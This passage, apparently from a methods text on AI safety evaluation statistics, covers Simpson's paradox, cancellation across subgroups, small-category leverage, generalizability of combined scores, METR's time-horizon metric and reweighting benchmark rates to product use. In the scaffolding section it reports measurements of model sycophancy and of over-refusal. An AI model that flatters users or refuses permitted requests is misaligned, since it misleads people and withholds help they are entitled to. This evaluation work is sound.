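Researchers often call any misleading average "Simpson's paradox." *De-paradox Tree* (2026) proposes an algorithm for detecting and explaining such cases, and uses the term for two situations. In the first, confounder imbalance, the subgroups agree with one another and only the pooled result differs, as with P and Q. In the second, heterogeneous effects, the subgroups disagree and some match the pooled result.

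Reversed and hidden differences need different remedies. If the difference between two models goes the same way in every subgroup, using the same subgroup weights for both is enough to rank them correctly. If it goes different ways, opposite differences can cancel in the average even with identical weights, so the evaluator has to report each subgroup's result separately. For example, a change that makes a model ten points safer on fraud and ten points less safe on self-harm has no effect on an average that weights them equally.

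Disagreement between subgroups also means that new weights can change a ranking. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which examined how test scores depend on the mix of subjects, 29.5% of model pairs had a different order in science than in art and sports. If one model leads by $g$ points in science and trails by $h$ points in art and sports, the overall lead changes hands when science has a weight of

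$$\frac{h}{g+h}$$

That model leads by two points in science and trails by six in the other subject, so it would come out ahead only if science had more than 75% of the weight. When one model in a pair scores higher in both subjects, no weighting would change their order. A rank change caused by weighting is not Simpson's paradox, because neither model was better in every subject.

### Bias training that helped on average

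In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested whether training a model to be fairer about gender changes its answers about other groups. They used BBQ, a benchmark on social stereotypes that asks its questions in two versions. The ambiguous version might mention a male and a female teacher and ask which one is bad at the job. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown" or an equivalent. The disambiguated version adds the missing facts, so the right answer is one of the two people. Each version makes up half of the questions on every subject.

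The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 3,847 of the gender questions, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They tested the models on held-out gender questions and on all the questions about other attributes, such as age, religion and disability. Pooled accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. The table shows the results for physical appearance.

| Model | Ambiguous | Disambiguated | Pooled |
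|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% (−11.0) | 47.3% → 72.5% (+25.1) | 68.7% → 75.1% (+6.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% (−14.3) | 68.0% → 88.2% (+20.3) | 62.8% → 65.7% (+3.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% (−2.4) | 66.9% → 75.6% (+8.8) | 77.5% → 80.7% (+3.2) |

All three models got worse at recognising when they couldn't know the answer, but larger gains on the disambiguated questions hid this. Averaging over attributes would also have hidden it, because average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose in all three models, by 2.8 to 3.7 points. Llama's accuracy also fell by 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and by 4.0 points on those about disability, although its pooled accuracy rose for both.

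These results are a case of cancellation, though Paraschou and colleagues connect them with Simpson's paradox. In a strict reversal, accuracy would fall on both versions while pooled accuracy rose. That can't happen when the test consists of the same questions, in equal halves, before and after training.

Counting invalid answers as wrong would alter the size of each change but not its direction. The published accuracies match those calculated from valid answers only, and Mistral often failed to follow the required format before its training. On ambiguous questions about appearance, it gave 757 valid answers out of 788 before training and 787 after. If the invalid answers were counted as wrong, its loss on those questions would shrink from 11.0 points to 7.6, and its pooled gain would grow from 6.5 points to 11.0.

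The results also don't prove that the models became more prejudiced about appearance, because naming anyone in answer to an ambiguous question counts as an error, whether or not the choice fits a stereotype. If the training had simply made the models more willing to name someone, accuracy on ambiguous questions should have fallen for every attribute, but it rose for race and ethnicity in all three models.

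### Four benchmarks under three scaffolds

A scaffold is the software around a model that organises its work, for example by splitting a task into steps and calling the model on each. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models four safety benchmarks, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
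- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- Map-reduce has the model break the question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers.

The benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA, a set of questions on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench that checks whether a model refuses the right requests. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and analysed 60,112 responses.

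Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. The drops for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were small enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points either way. But on individual benchmarks, ReAct lowered refusal scores by 5.2 points, and the multi-agent scaffold lowered BBQ scores by 7.6 points and raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1.

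Even the BBQ figure averages two opposite changes. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on disambiguated ones from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic probably made models more cautious, which helps only when "unknown" is the right answer. Despite the finding of equivalence, someone who used this scaffold for questions with clear answers would get about one more wrong answer for every six questions.

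Map-reduce's loss of 7.3 points depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. It lowered scores on TruthfulQA by 19.3 points and raised them on the refusal benchmark by 6.7. In a test made up of only these two, map-reduce would look harmful if TruthfulQA had more than about 26% of the weight and helpful if it had less. Part of the loss also occurred because the scaffold rarely included the options for multiple-choice questions in the calls that worked on the parts. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

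The clearest cancellation was in the share of answers that resisted sycophancy.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| **Pooled** | **33.8%** | **34.2%** | **+0.4** |

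A developer who read only the bottom row would expect map-reduce to make no difference, whichever model the product used. The models changed in different directions, so this isn't Simpson's paradox either.

The pooled gains were larger in the first version of the study. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's LessWrong post about that version, reported that the three scaffolds improved the average by 2.1 to 2.5 points. The revised figures are 0.3 for ReAct, 2.1 for the multi-agent scaffold and 0.4 for map-reduce. Between the two versions, Gringras removed 2,000 sycophancy responses that were labelled as Gemini 3 Pro but came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the apparent gain from ReAct and map-reduce therefore came from one mislabelled model, while the large changes for Opus and Llama 4 stayed the same.

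Removing those responses also created nearly a true reversal. With direct prompting, Gemini 3 Pro has a pooled score of 89.6% and Opus 85.2%. But Opus's score includes about 500 sycophancy questions, on which it scored 49%, and Gemini's no longer includes any. The published figures imply that Opus did better on the benchmarks both models took. It scored about 95.5% on BBQ and TruthfulQA combined, against Gemini's 93.5%, and about 88% on the refusal benchmark, where Gemini scored below 80%. Without the sycophancy questions, Opus's pooled score would be about 94%. Simpson's paradox strictly requires a rate for both models in every group, so this is a limiting case, in which Gemini's pooled score gives no weight to the hardest group.

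A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how weights can decide a ranking. It put 70 sycophancy questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, with and without a scaffold. GPT-5.2 gave more good answers than Opus on the multiple-choice versions (57.1% to 42.1%) and fewer on the open-ended ones (60.0% to 75.0%). Across both formats, each model gave 164 good answers out of 280, so any extra weight on one format would break the tie. Part of the gap between formats may come from scoring, since a model judged the open-ended answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones.

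### The reliability of a combined score

If rankings change so much between benchmarks, a combined score may say little about how the models would rank on other benchmarks. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, measures this with a coefficient between 0 and 1:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{ms}^2}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mb}^2}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_s n_b}}$$

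Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance in the models' general level of safety. The terms $\sigma_{ms}^2$ and $\sigma_{mb}^2$ measure how much the effects of particular scaffolds and benchmarks vary between models, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. Gringras used four benchmarks and four configurations, counting direct prompting, so $n_b$ and $n_s$ are both 4. A coefficient near 1 means other benchmarks and scaffolds would give nearly the same ranking, and one near 0 means the ranking mostly reflects which ones the evaluator happened to choose.

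The first version of the study estimated $G$ at 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. Gringras concluded in the LessWrong post that no combined score from these data had any reliability, which seemed to make separate reporting "a mathematical necessity". The data don't support that conclusion, because the interval includes values that would make a combined score quite useful. An estimate of exactly zero can also be an artefact of the method. When the data are noisy, the estimate of a small variance may come out negative, and statisticians then usually set it to zero.

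The revised estimate is 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, and the paper now says it hasn't shown the reliability to be zero. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and a method that can include Gemini despite its missing results gives 0.37. The intervals for all three estimates include zero.

The interval is so wide mainly because the main estimate uses only five models, too few to estimate precisely how much models vary in general. Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the models but keeping the same four benchmarks, so it leaves out the uncertainty about whether another four would give a similar answer. The published estimates imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for the models' general levels and about 4.5 points for the error from this particular choice of tests. Gringras estimates that twelve benchmarks and eight configurations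 would raise $G$ to only about 0.51.

This is a good reason not to approve a model for release based on this combined score, but other combined scores may still be useful. The coefficient treats the benchmarks as a sample from a larger population of possible tests. A buyer who cares about only these four properties, and has chosen weights for them, doesn't need the ranking to hold for any others.

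### When the pooled rate is the right one

Comparing models within subgroups isn't always better. In the table below, two versions of one model answered the same 1,000 harmful requests, and the evaluator grouped the responses by how they begin. The counts are the same as those for P and Q.

| Harmful responses | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a refusal | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
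| Begins to help | 270 of 900 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| **All responses** | **27.1%** | **5.8%** |

The new version has a higher rate of harm in both groups, but it is safer overall, with 58 harmful responses to the same requests instead of 271. It opens with a refusal 800 more times than the old version. The requests it still helps with may be the ones whose danger is hardest to recognise, which would explain its 40% rate of harm on them. A developer who standardised these results to equal weights would get 15.5% for the old version and 21% for the new one, and would mistakenly keep the old version.

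The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick made this argument in 1981 with two examples that use the same numbers. In the medical example, 50% of patients who took a treatment recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't. But both men and women recovered less often with the treatment. The rates were 60% with it and 70% without it for men, and 20% and 30% for women. Men were more likely to take the treatment and more likely to recover whether or not they took it, so a doctor should rely on the separate results for men and women and not prescribe it.

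In the agricultural story, the same numbers describe two varieties of a plant. One variety gives a high yield more often overall, but less often among both tall plants and short ones. That variety grows taller, and its height is part of how it produces more, so a farmer should follow the pooled result and plant it.

The doctor's problem differs from the farmer's in a way the numbers alone don't show. Lindley and Novick explained the difference by asking which of the observed cases a new case resembles. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later argued that the difference is about cause and effect. In Pearl's account, separate comparisons are right when the grouping factor influences both the choice of treatment and the result, as sex does in the medical story. They are misleading when the treatment changes the grouping factor and the question is about the treatment's whole effect, as with the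 height of the plants.

Checking that a variable came before the treatment helps, but it isn't enough. Pearl showed that splitting the data by such a variable can also create a false difference if one hidden factor affects both the variable and who gets the treatment, and another affects both the variable and the result.

For P and Q, the testers chose the type of request before either model responded, so the separate rates are the right ones to compare. In real use, P's users might reword their requests as adversarial ones after a refusal, and P's own behavior would then have caused part of the difference in the mix of requests. In that case neither the separate nor the pooled rates would give a fair comparison, and the evaluator would have to follow each user's goal from the first message.

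The Berkeley case shows that the choice between pooled and separate rates also depends on the question. An applicant's sex may influence which department they apply to, so the pooled rates reflect whatever leads women to apply to departments with fewer places. Those rates are relevant to someone studying women's access to graduate education, but someone studying whether departments treated their own applicants equally needs the separate rates.

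Gringras's explanation for the sycophancy results relies on comparing groups that the treatment itself created. Under map-reduce, the sub-questions that a model wrote sometimes repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Compared with direct prompting, map-reduce lowered sycophancy by 4.3 points in the 1,528 cases where they didn't, and raised it by 6.2 points in the 945 cases where they did. This doesn't show that keeping the user's views out of the sub-questions would solve the problem, because the models decided when to repeat them and may have done so mostly on questions where map-reduce would have made them more sycophantic anyway. Gringras accepts that comparing these groups can't establish a cause. An experiment that removed the user's views from a random selection of sub-questions could show whether repeating them increases sycophancy.

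Excluding responses is another way of grouping by outcome. The scoring program couldn't read 3.4% of Gemini's answers to BBQ and TruthfulQA under ReAct, compared with 1.0% under direct prompting. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if the evaluator excludes them. The first figure is more useful to a customer whose software can't use an unreadable answer. The second covers only readable answers, which come from slightly different sets of questions in the two conditions.

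### Groups chosen after the results

An analyst who has seen the results can often find a grouping that reverses them. Suppose model R fails on 10 of 100 prompts and model S on 20 of the same 100, and the analyst then groups the responses by length.

| Failures | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Long responses | 9 of 10 (90%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Short responses | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0 of 70 (0%) |
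| **All responses** | **10%** | **20%** |

R now looks worse in both groups, although it fails half as often on the same prompts. If grouping by length hadn't reversed the result, the analyst could have tried tone, formatting or the presence of some phrase. All of these are properties of the response, so the groups can have different sizes for different models. Grouping by prompt instead would have prevented the reversal, because each group would have had the same number of prompts for every model.

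Even then, an analyst can search for a category in which the safer model happens to do badly. Suppose two models both have a true failure rate of 10% in each of 20 categories, and each is tested on 50 prompts per category, with independent responses. By chance alone, the first model has about a 49% probability of showing a failure rate at least 12 points higher than the second's in at least one category.

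## How a few prompts or tasks can decide a score

Many categories have fewer than 50 prompts. A failure rate measured on so few prompts is noisy, however the evaluator later combines it with the rates for other categories. If every category also gets equal weight, each prompt in a small category affects the overall score more than a prompt in a large one.

### Small groups at both ends of a ranking

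In the earlier partial pooling example, the observed failure rate had a typical error of 9.5 points in a category of ten prompts and 1.9 points in a category of 240. Such errors also distort rankings.

A hypothetical benchmark has ten categories with 10 prompts each and ten with 240 each. If a model's true failure rate is 10% in every category, each small category has a 35% chance of showing no failures and a 26% chance of showing a failure rate of 20% or more. Either result is practically impossible in a large category. When the categories are ranked by failure rate, small ones have a 94% chance of taking both first and last place, even though the model is equally safe in every category.

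The statistician Howard Wainer collected real examples of this. The American counties with the lowest and highest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and have few people. Foundations paid to break up large schools partly because small schools were common among the best, but small schools were also common among the worst.

Safety results need the same caution. Larsen found no unstable prompts among the 15 about self-harm, but this is weak evidence that these models are always consistent on that topic. If 18% of such prompts were unstable, a sample of 15 would still contain none about one time in 20. The contrast with copyright prompts, however, is far too large to be luck.

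### Equal weights and unequal leverage

If category $c$ has weight $w_c$ in the score and contains $n_c$ prompts with one response each, changing one response from safe to unsafe raises the score by $w_c/n_c$. This is the leverage of a single prompt. If the prompts are independent, the variance of the score is

$$\sum_c w_c^2\,\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}$$

Here is a benchmark with four categories of 240 prompts and one of 10, all with a 10% failure rate.

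| | Each large category | Small category |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 240 | 10 |
| Weight in the macro-average | 20% | 20% |
| Effect of one more failure | 0.08 points | 2 points |
| Share of the score's variance | 3.6% | 86% |

The small category has 1% of the prompts but accounts for 86% of the variance. One failure there counts as much as 24 failures in the large categories, so a two-point difference between models on this benchmark may come from a single response.

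The macro-average has a standard error of 2.05 points, compared with 0.96 for the micro-average. Doubling all four large categories would take 960 new prompts and reduce the macro-average's standard error only to 1.97. Adding 30 prompts to the small category would reduce it to 1.22.

A micro-average would also remove the problem, since changing the result on any one prompt would move the score by the same 0.1 points. But the small category would then count for only 1% of the score, and it may be the most important one. Even if the evaluator knew that category's exact failure rate, someone would still have to decide whether it should count for 20% of the score or 1%.

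### Leaving out one group at a time

A simple way to find out whether a group decides a score is to calculate the score again without it. Let $M$ be the full score and $M_{-c}$ the score without category $c$, with the other weights scaled up to add to 1. Since $M = w_c\,p_c + (1-w_c)\,M_{-c}$,

$$M - M_{-c} = w_c\,(p_c - M_{-c})$$

A group of prompts or tasks moves the score a lot only if it has a large weight and its failure rate differs from that of the rest. If a heavily weighted category has the same failure rate as the rest, dropping it doesn't change the score.

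The two invented models in the opening section had macro-averages of 14.0% and 6.7% over three categories. Leaving out each category in turn gives these results.

| Category left out | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 6.7% | 7.3 |
| Fraud | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| Harassment | 16% | 7% | 9 |
| Self-harm | 6% | 5% | 1 |

Model B is safer in every row, so the ranking doesn't depend on any one category. But most of the gap between the models comes from the 50 self-harm prompts, which make up 5% of the benchmark. A company whose product never deals with self-harm should treat the models as nearly equal.

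This check can miss a weakness that several groups share, because dropping one group leaves the others in place and the score may hardly change. Evaluators should therefore also drop related groups together, such as those with the same author or source.

A related check, leave-one-group-out cross-validation, suits scores that come from a fitted statistical model. The evaluator fits the model without one group, predicts the results for that group, and repeats this for every group. Large errors mean the pattern in the other groups doesn't extend to the omitted one. Leaving out single prompts would be a weaker test, because the model would still be fitted to similar prompts from the same group.

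### METR's time horizon

When a score comes from a fitted curve, nobody sets an item's leverage directly, and that leverage can be hard to see. The best-known case is the time horizon, a measure of how well AI agents can carry out long tasks on their own. METR, a research nonprofit, publishes it for leading models. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it tends to prioritize measurements that someone will use to assess risks from autonomous AI.

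A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which is usually several times longer than the model takes. The version METR introduced in January 2026 uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are very short tasks from a set called SWAA, 157 are from a larger set called HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Each model usually attempts each task six to eight times.

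METR fits a curve much like the ones in item response theory, with the length of the task in place of its difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each model has its own $h$ and $\beta$. A model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of length $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so a steeper curve brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% one.

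The tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. In the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as four. This is a compromise between a micro-average, in which the family would count as 16, and a macro-average, in which it would count as one. Dropping the weights changes the results by less than 10%, so this choice matters little.

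METR estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the existing set, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. Repeating this many times gives a spread of estimates, from which METR takes a 95% confidence interval. The interval shows how much the result might have changed with a different selection of similar tasks.

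A simplified calculation shows how much one task can matter. Assume that the slope is fixed, all tasks have equal weight, and there are $k$ tasks for each doubling of task length. The best-fitting curve must predict the same total number of successes as the model achieved. Sliding the curve one doubling toward longer tasks adds about $k(1-q)$ predicted successes, where $q$ is the predicted success rate on the longest tasks in the suite. One more solved task therefore raises the time horizon by about

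$$\frac{1}{k\,(1-q)} \text{ doublings}$$

Critics of METR's original suite counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the time horizons of most leading models in 2025. With only seven tasks per doubling of length, one more success raises the horizon by about 10% for a model that always fails the longest tasks, by 22% for a model that solves half of them, and by over 60% for a model that solves 80%. This effect grows without limit as the model's success rate on the longest tasks approaches 100%.

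In January, METR (2026) added longer tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

### The public tasks and Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had the longest 50% time horizon of any model up to then, at 11 hours 59 minutes. In a March research note, METR tested how much this figure depended on the choice of tasks and methods. One test left out the tasks that anyone can read online, which make up about 15% of the suite. This changed the horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models, but it reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

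METR traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, whose tasks are all public. On four of the five tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Together, these gains equal fewer than three more tasks solved out of 228.

Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 had not trained on the published tasks, and simple checks found no sign that it had memorised them. The model also does well on other problems that, like RE-Bench tasks, involve improving a measured quantity. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can move a result this far by chance. Neither figure is clearly right. Someone who needs a model to speed up training code has good reason to count the RE-Bench tasks, while someone doing other software work might prefer the lower figure.

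The case also shows the weakness of dropping one group at a time. Each RE-Bench task appears, from its name, to be its own family. If so, each has full weight in the fit, and leaving out one family at a time would never remove all five together.

### How extra successes can lower the estimate

In another test from the same note, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

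If a hypothetical model attempts tasks of only two lengths, a fitted curve with two unknowns passes exactly through its success rates at both lengths.

| | 15-minute tasks | 8-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original results | 95% | 60% | 2.1 hours | 13.9 hours |
| Better on short tasks | 99% | 60% | 3.6 hours | 11.2 hours |

The results on the eight-hour tasks haven't changed, but a curve that starts at 99% and reaches 60% at eight hours falls more steeply than one that starts at 95%. If it continues at that slope, it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

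In METR's data, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. The fitting method penalizes a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% ten times as much as a failure on a task at 50%, so these failures make the fitted curve shallower. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results constrain the curve at that end. Short tasks therefore affect the 12-hour estimate, even though they provide almost no evidence about whether a model can work for 12 hours. METR found a substantial fall only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the end of the suite.

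Giving all models the same slope removes most of this leverage, because one model's failures on easy tasks can then barely change its slope. METR tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve and checked most of them by leaving out one family at a time. The shared slope predicted the missing families best. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that a shared slope did better for 26 models, on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Based on METR's figures, a shared slope would put Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours.

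Nguyen and Fithian also question whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. In their analysis, tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because difficulty changes so little between two and 30 minutes, a small change in a model's results can greatly change its time horizon within that range.

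### A typical task or a random one

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, which led to a dispute about what METR's 80% horizon describes. The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* identified two meanings. The typical-task horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The random-task horizon is the length at which the model succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. Someone who wants to hand a new task to a model needs the random-task horizon.

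The difference can be large. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task. Suppose also that half of all tasks are as hard as typical tasks eight times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks an eighth as long. On one-hour tasks, the model then succeeds 33% of the time on the hard half and 97% on the easy half, an average of 65%. Its average reaches 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes. On four-hour tasks, the rates are 11% and 89%, which average 50%, so the two meanings agree there.

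The post argued that METR ignores this variation and reports the typical version, and so overstates current ability at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post's statistical model gave 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

METR's researchers replied in the comments that their method is closer to describing a random task than a typical one. They fit the curve to all the attempts, on hard and easy tasks alike, without calculating the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, and the variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower. The critic then conceded that it was wrong to say the method describes a typical task, but still doubted that it describes a random one, since METR doesn't explicitly average over difficulty. The post's summary and main text still make the original claim.

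METR has the better argument. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon in terms of random tasks of a given length, and an ordinary regression on length estimates that if its curve has the right shape. One of METR's alternative methods was a rolling average of success rates over tasks of similar length, which measures performance on random tasks with very few assumptions. Across the reasonable methods, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about two, so a tenfold error should have shown up.

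A statistician who works with METR suggested a reason for the post's very low figures. For many tasks, the time a human needs is only an estimate, and treating errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty exaggerates the variation between tasks and lowers the random version of the horizon. The statistician's own model, which handled those tasks separately, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading models.

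Even a correct average over random tasks doesn't give the chance of success on a particular one. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What the error bars cover

METR mainly replies to complaints about precision by pointing to the uncertainty already shown in its published intervals. Its original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note published by METR, one of the metric's main authors wrote that "we mean those error bars" and had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central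 estimate of 12 hours literally.

This fairly answers the complaint about public tasks, since 7 hours 11 minutes is well inside that interval. The fault lies with people who quote "12 hours" without the range. Comparing two models is somewhat safer than the overlapping intervals suggest, because both attempted the same tasks and the same ones tend to be hard for both. The same author still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

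However, the intervals treat the human times as exact. METR's analysis suggests that, in about 80% of cases, one person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length and an expert's estimate is within a factor of four. Many of the longest tasks in the suite therefore probably have recorded times that are too high, for the same reason that small counties top the cancer tables. Capping every task at eight hours lowers recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. A method that adds noise to the times and extrapolates back to zero noise suggests a fall of 25% to 40% for Opus 4.6, though this estimate is very uncertain.

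In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation. This widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time, the time the best models take to double their time horizon, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

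The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. Errors that affect only long tasks can change the slope, since only recent models can do those tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

Changing the tasks has also changed the measured trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says the update showed the importance of defining which tasks the measure should cover.

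By May 2026, models had become too capable for that suite, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update on November 20 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

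In one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two results would barely have changed the average if METR had combined them with results from a few hundred coding tasks. But two tasks are better evidence of particular weaknesses than of how well models exercise judgement in general.

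### When a rare group should decide the score

High leverage is sometimes correct. In the formula for expected harm, a rare category can have a large weight if its failures are harmful enough. If one request in a thousand concerns mass-casualty weapons, and an unsafe response to one of those does 10,000 times as much harm as an unsafe response to any other request, the weapons category has 10 / (10 + 0.999), or 91%, of the weight. A buyer who wants the least expected harm should then base the choice almost entirely on this rare category.

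No single prompt should have that much influence, however. If an evaluator wrote 1,000 prompts in the same proportions as these requests, only one would be about weapons, and the response to it would determine 91% of the score. The remedy is to write many more weapons prompts and leave the category's weight alone. For a fixed total number of equally expensive prompts, the variance of the score is lowest when

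$$n_c \;\propto\; w_c\,h_c\,\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$$

where $w_c$ is now the category's share of requests and $h_c$ the harm per unsafe response. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule of this kind in 1934. If both categories have the same failure rate, 909 of the 1,000 prompts should be about weapons. Even if the model fails on only 0.1% of weapons prompts and 10% of the others, the share should be about half.

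These weights depend on a guess about harm. If an unsafe response about weapons is 1,000 times as harmful as other unsafe responses, rather than 10,000 times, the weapons category's weight falls from 91% to 50%. Since nobody knows the ratio within a factor of ten, an evaluator should publish the rate for the most serious category separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Sometimes a single task largely decides an assessment because it is the closest to the dangerous capability being assessed. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 at AI research tasks with checkable results. METR is open about how much that judgement depends on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which was its main evidence along with information from Anthropic. The task is named after a public contest in training a small language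 model quickly. Such work is a small part of what METR worries AI could automate, so the task deserves more weight than an ordinary coding problem. But one task can't show whether the model is better at AI research in general or just at this kind of optimisation, a doubt that the RE-Bench results also raised about Opus 4.6. Testing the model on a few different research tasks would do more to resolve that doubt than many more attempts at the same one.

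## From a benchmark's prompts to actual use

An evaluator can't tell from a model's average failure rate on a benchmark how often the model will fail in a product, even if the rate for every prompt is known exactly. Users send a different mix of prompts from the one the benchmark's designers wrote, and most of their messages aren't about anything dangerous.

### One model in two products

The usual correction is to reweight. If $w_c$ is the share of a product's messages that fall in category $c$, and $p_c$ is the model's failure rate there, the expected failure rate in use is

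$$\sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

This is the earlier formula for expected harm, with every failure counted equally. Model A, the invented model from the opening section, failed on 2% of fraud prompts, 10% of harassment prompts and 30% of self-harm prompts. Suppose it also fails on 0.01% of ordinary messages, which the benchmark left out. Suppose too that two companies build it into products that each receive 100,000 messages.

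| Category | Bank assistant: messages | Unsafe replies | Companion app: messages | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 2 |
| Harassment | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 10 | 3 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Everything else | 98,890 | 10 | 96,900 | 10 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | **43 (0.04%)** | 100,000 | **712 (0.7%)** |

The same model fails about 17 times as often in the companion app as at the bank. Neither rate is close to the benchmark's micro-average of 4.6% or its macro-average of 14%. At the bank, almost a quarter of the unsafe replies are to ordinary messages, which the benchmark doesn't test.

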